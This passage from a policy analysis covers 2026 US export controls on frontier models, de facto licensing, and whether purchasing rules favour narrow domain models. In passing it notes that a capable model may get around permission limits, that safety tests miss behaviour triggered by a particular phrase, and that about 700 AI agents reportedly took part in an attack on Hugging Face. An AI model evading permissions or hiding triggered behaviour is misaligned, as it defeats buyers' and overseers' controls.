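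Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls formally barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Americans lost access too. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that US law treats giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), so it could not keep the models on for Americans alone. The government let vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

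The order's legal basis was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export law a possible "strained fit" and notes that in 2025 the department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list. The order still affected other developers. OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and waited until July for approval of a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls makes the scheme voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the scheme's rules in August but kept them secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models they covered.

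On paper, the US scheme doesn't separate narrow models from general ones, so it could cover a narrow model built for hacking but not a general model that was bad at it. The scheme also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it probably wouldn't cover Kimi K3 or a domain model made from it.

### Does uncertain access favour narrower models?

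Buyers who fear losing a hosted model have a good reason to want weights they can keep, but less reason to want a narrow model. After the June order, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge predicted that companies and governments would explore models from outside the US, including Chinese open ones (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). All the alternatives he named were general models or companies that make them.

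A specialised product can fail along with the general model inside it. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that sells drafting and case-management tools to lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and had developers in Canada. It sued the US government over the order, claiming "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

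So far, the fear of losing access seems to have had little effect on spending. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. But Anthropic gained more ground than any other developer in July, the month after the order. Thomson Reuters did move document review from Claude to its own Qwen-based model, but its chief technology officer emphasised capability and cost, not access.

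The shift in OpenRouter traffic looks larger, but the order can't explain most of it. Chinese open-weight models had already overtaken US models by the time of the order, according to Gordon. Lawfare reports that they rose from under 2% of tokens in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

### What buyers could require

Buyers can set conditions that no AI law imposes, and some existing rules limit access to data and what accounts can do. The US health-privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum patient information needed for a given purpose, although it exempts doctors' requests for information to treat a patient. Federal security standards also require "least privilege" on all but the lowest-risk government systems, which means each account can do only what its work requires. A hospital that applied both rules to an insurance-claims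 agent would let it read the relevant records but not change a diagnosis. Both rules are the same for narrow and general models.

Recent federal policy doesn't push buyers towards less capable systems. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. That may well be sensible, since those hospitals need to find flaws before attackers do, but it is the opposite of requiring buyers to choose the least capable system that suffices. HSF Kramer also describes proposed contract terms that would let the government use any AI it buys however it chooses.

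A least-capable rule would have to cover all of a buyer's AI tools together. If narrow models suffice for nine of a hospital's ten tasks, a rule applied task by task still lets it buy a general agent for the tenth, and staff may then use that agent for everything. The hospital would have to restrict the agent to the one task that needs it. Someone would also have to decide what "suffices" means, which is difficult when studies conflict on whether OpenEvidence or a general model answers doctors' questions better.

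Tests outside the field would be easier to specify. A supplier could test its base and finished models on the same harmful requests, software tasks and long agent tasks, and report both sets of scores. If the finished model refused all 300 harmful requests in a test, the buyer could be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of similar ones. A test of that size would easily have caught the increase in harmful answers that Qi and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning. It would probably miss behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase or late in a long task.

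These rules bear on different parts of the case for domain models:

| Rule | What it could help secure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by intended use | The domain model performs well enough | Abilities outside the field |
| Least capable system that suffices | It replaces a general agent | Tasks that still need a general agent |
| Limits on permissions | It can do less harm | A capable model may find a way around them |
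| Tests outside the field | It can do less harm | Rare or hidden behaviour |
| EU systemic-risk duties and US access before release | Slower development or less use of general models, but only weakly | A developer can comply and carry on |

The last condition is the hardest to meet through any of these rules. The export-control order was the harshest measure of the year, but it kept Fable 5 from customers for less than three weeks, and Anthropic still had the model.

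### Narrow but dangerous systems

Rules that focus on general models can miss some of the most dangerous narrow ones. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences and can't write text, so it would probably not count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's test, however much computing its training took. The US scheme would miss it too, because its threshold is hacking ability. A government that encouraged laboratories to buy narrow models without closing this gap could increase demand for the biological tools that worry biosecurity researchers most.

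### Models that never reach a buyer

Purchasing rules also can't directly control the models that AI companies use internally, such as the roughly 700 agents that Nolan reports took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

EU law can apply earlier in a model's development than a purchasing rule can. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and it may learn this before training has finished. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased agent used for AI research. In the US, the voluntary scheme offers the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other partners, but by then the developer may have used it internally for months.

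A very large buyer could still put conditions on the developer instead of the product, for example by refusing to buy from any company that doesn't report accidents during internal testing. Hospitals and law firms probably spend too little to insist on this, but a national government might be able to. The US government has already used its position as a customer to pressure a developer, though for a different purpose. According to HSF Kramer, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had tried to limit how the government used its models.
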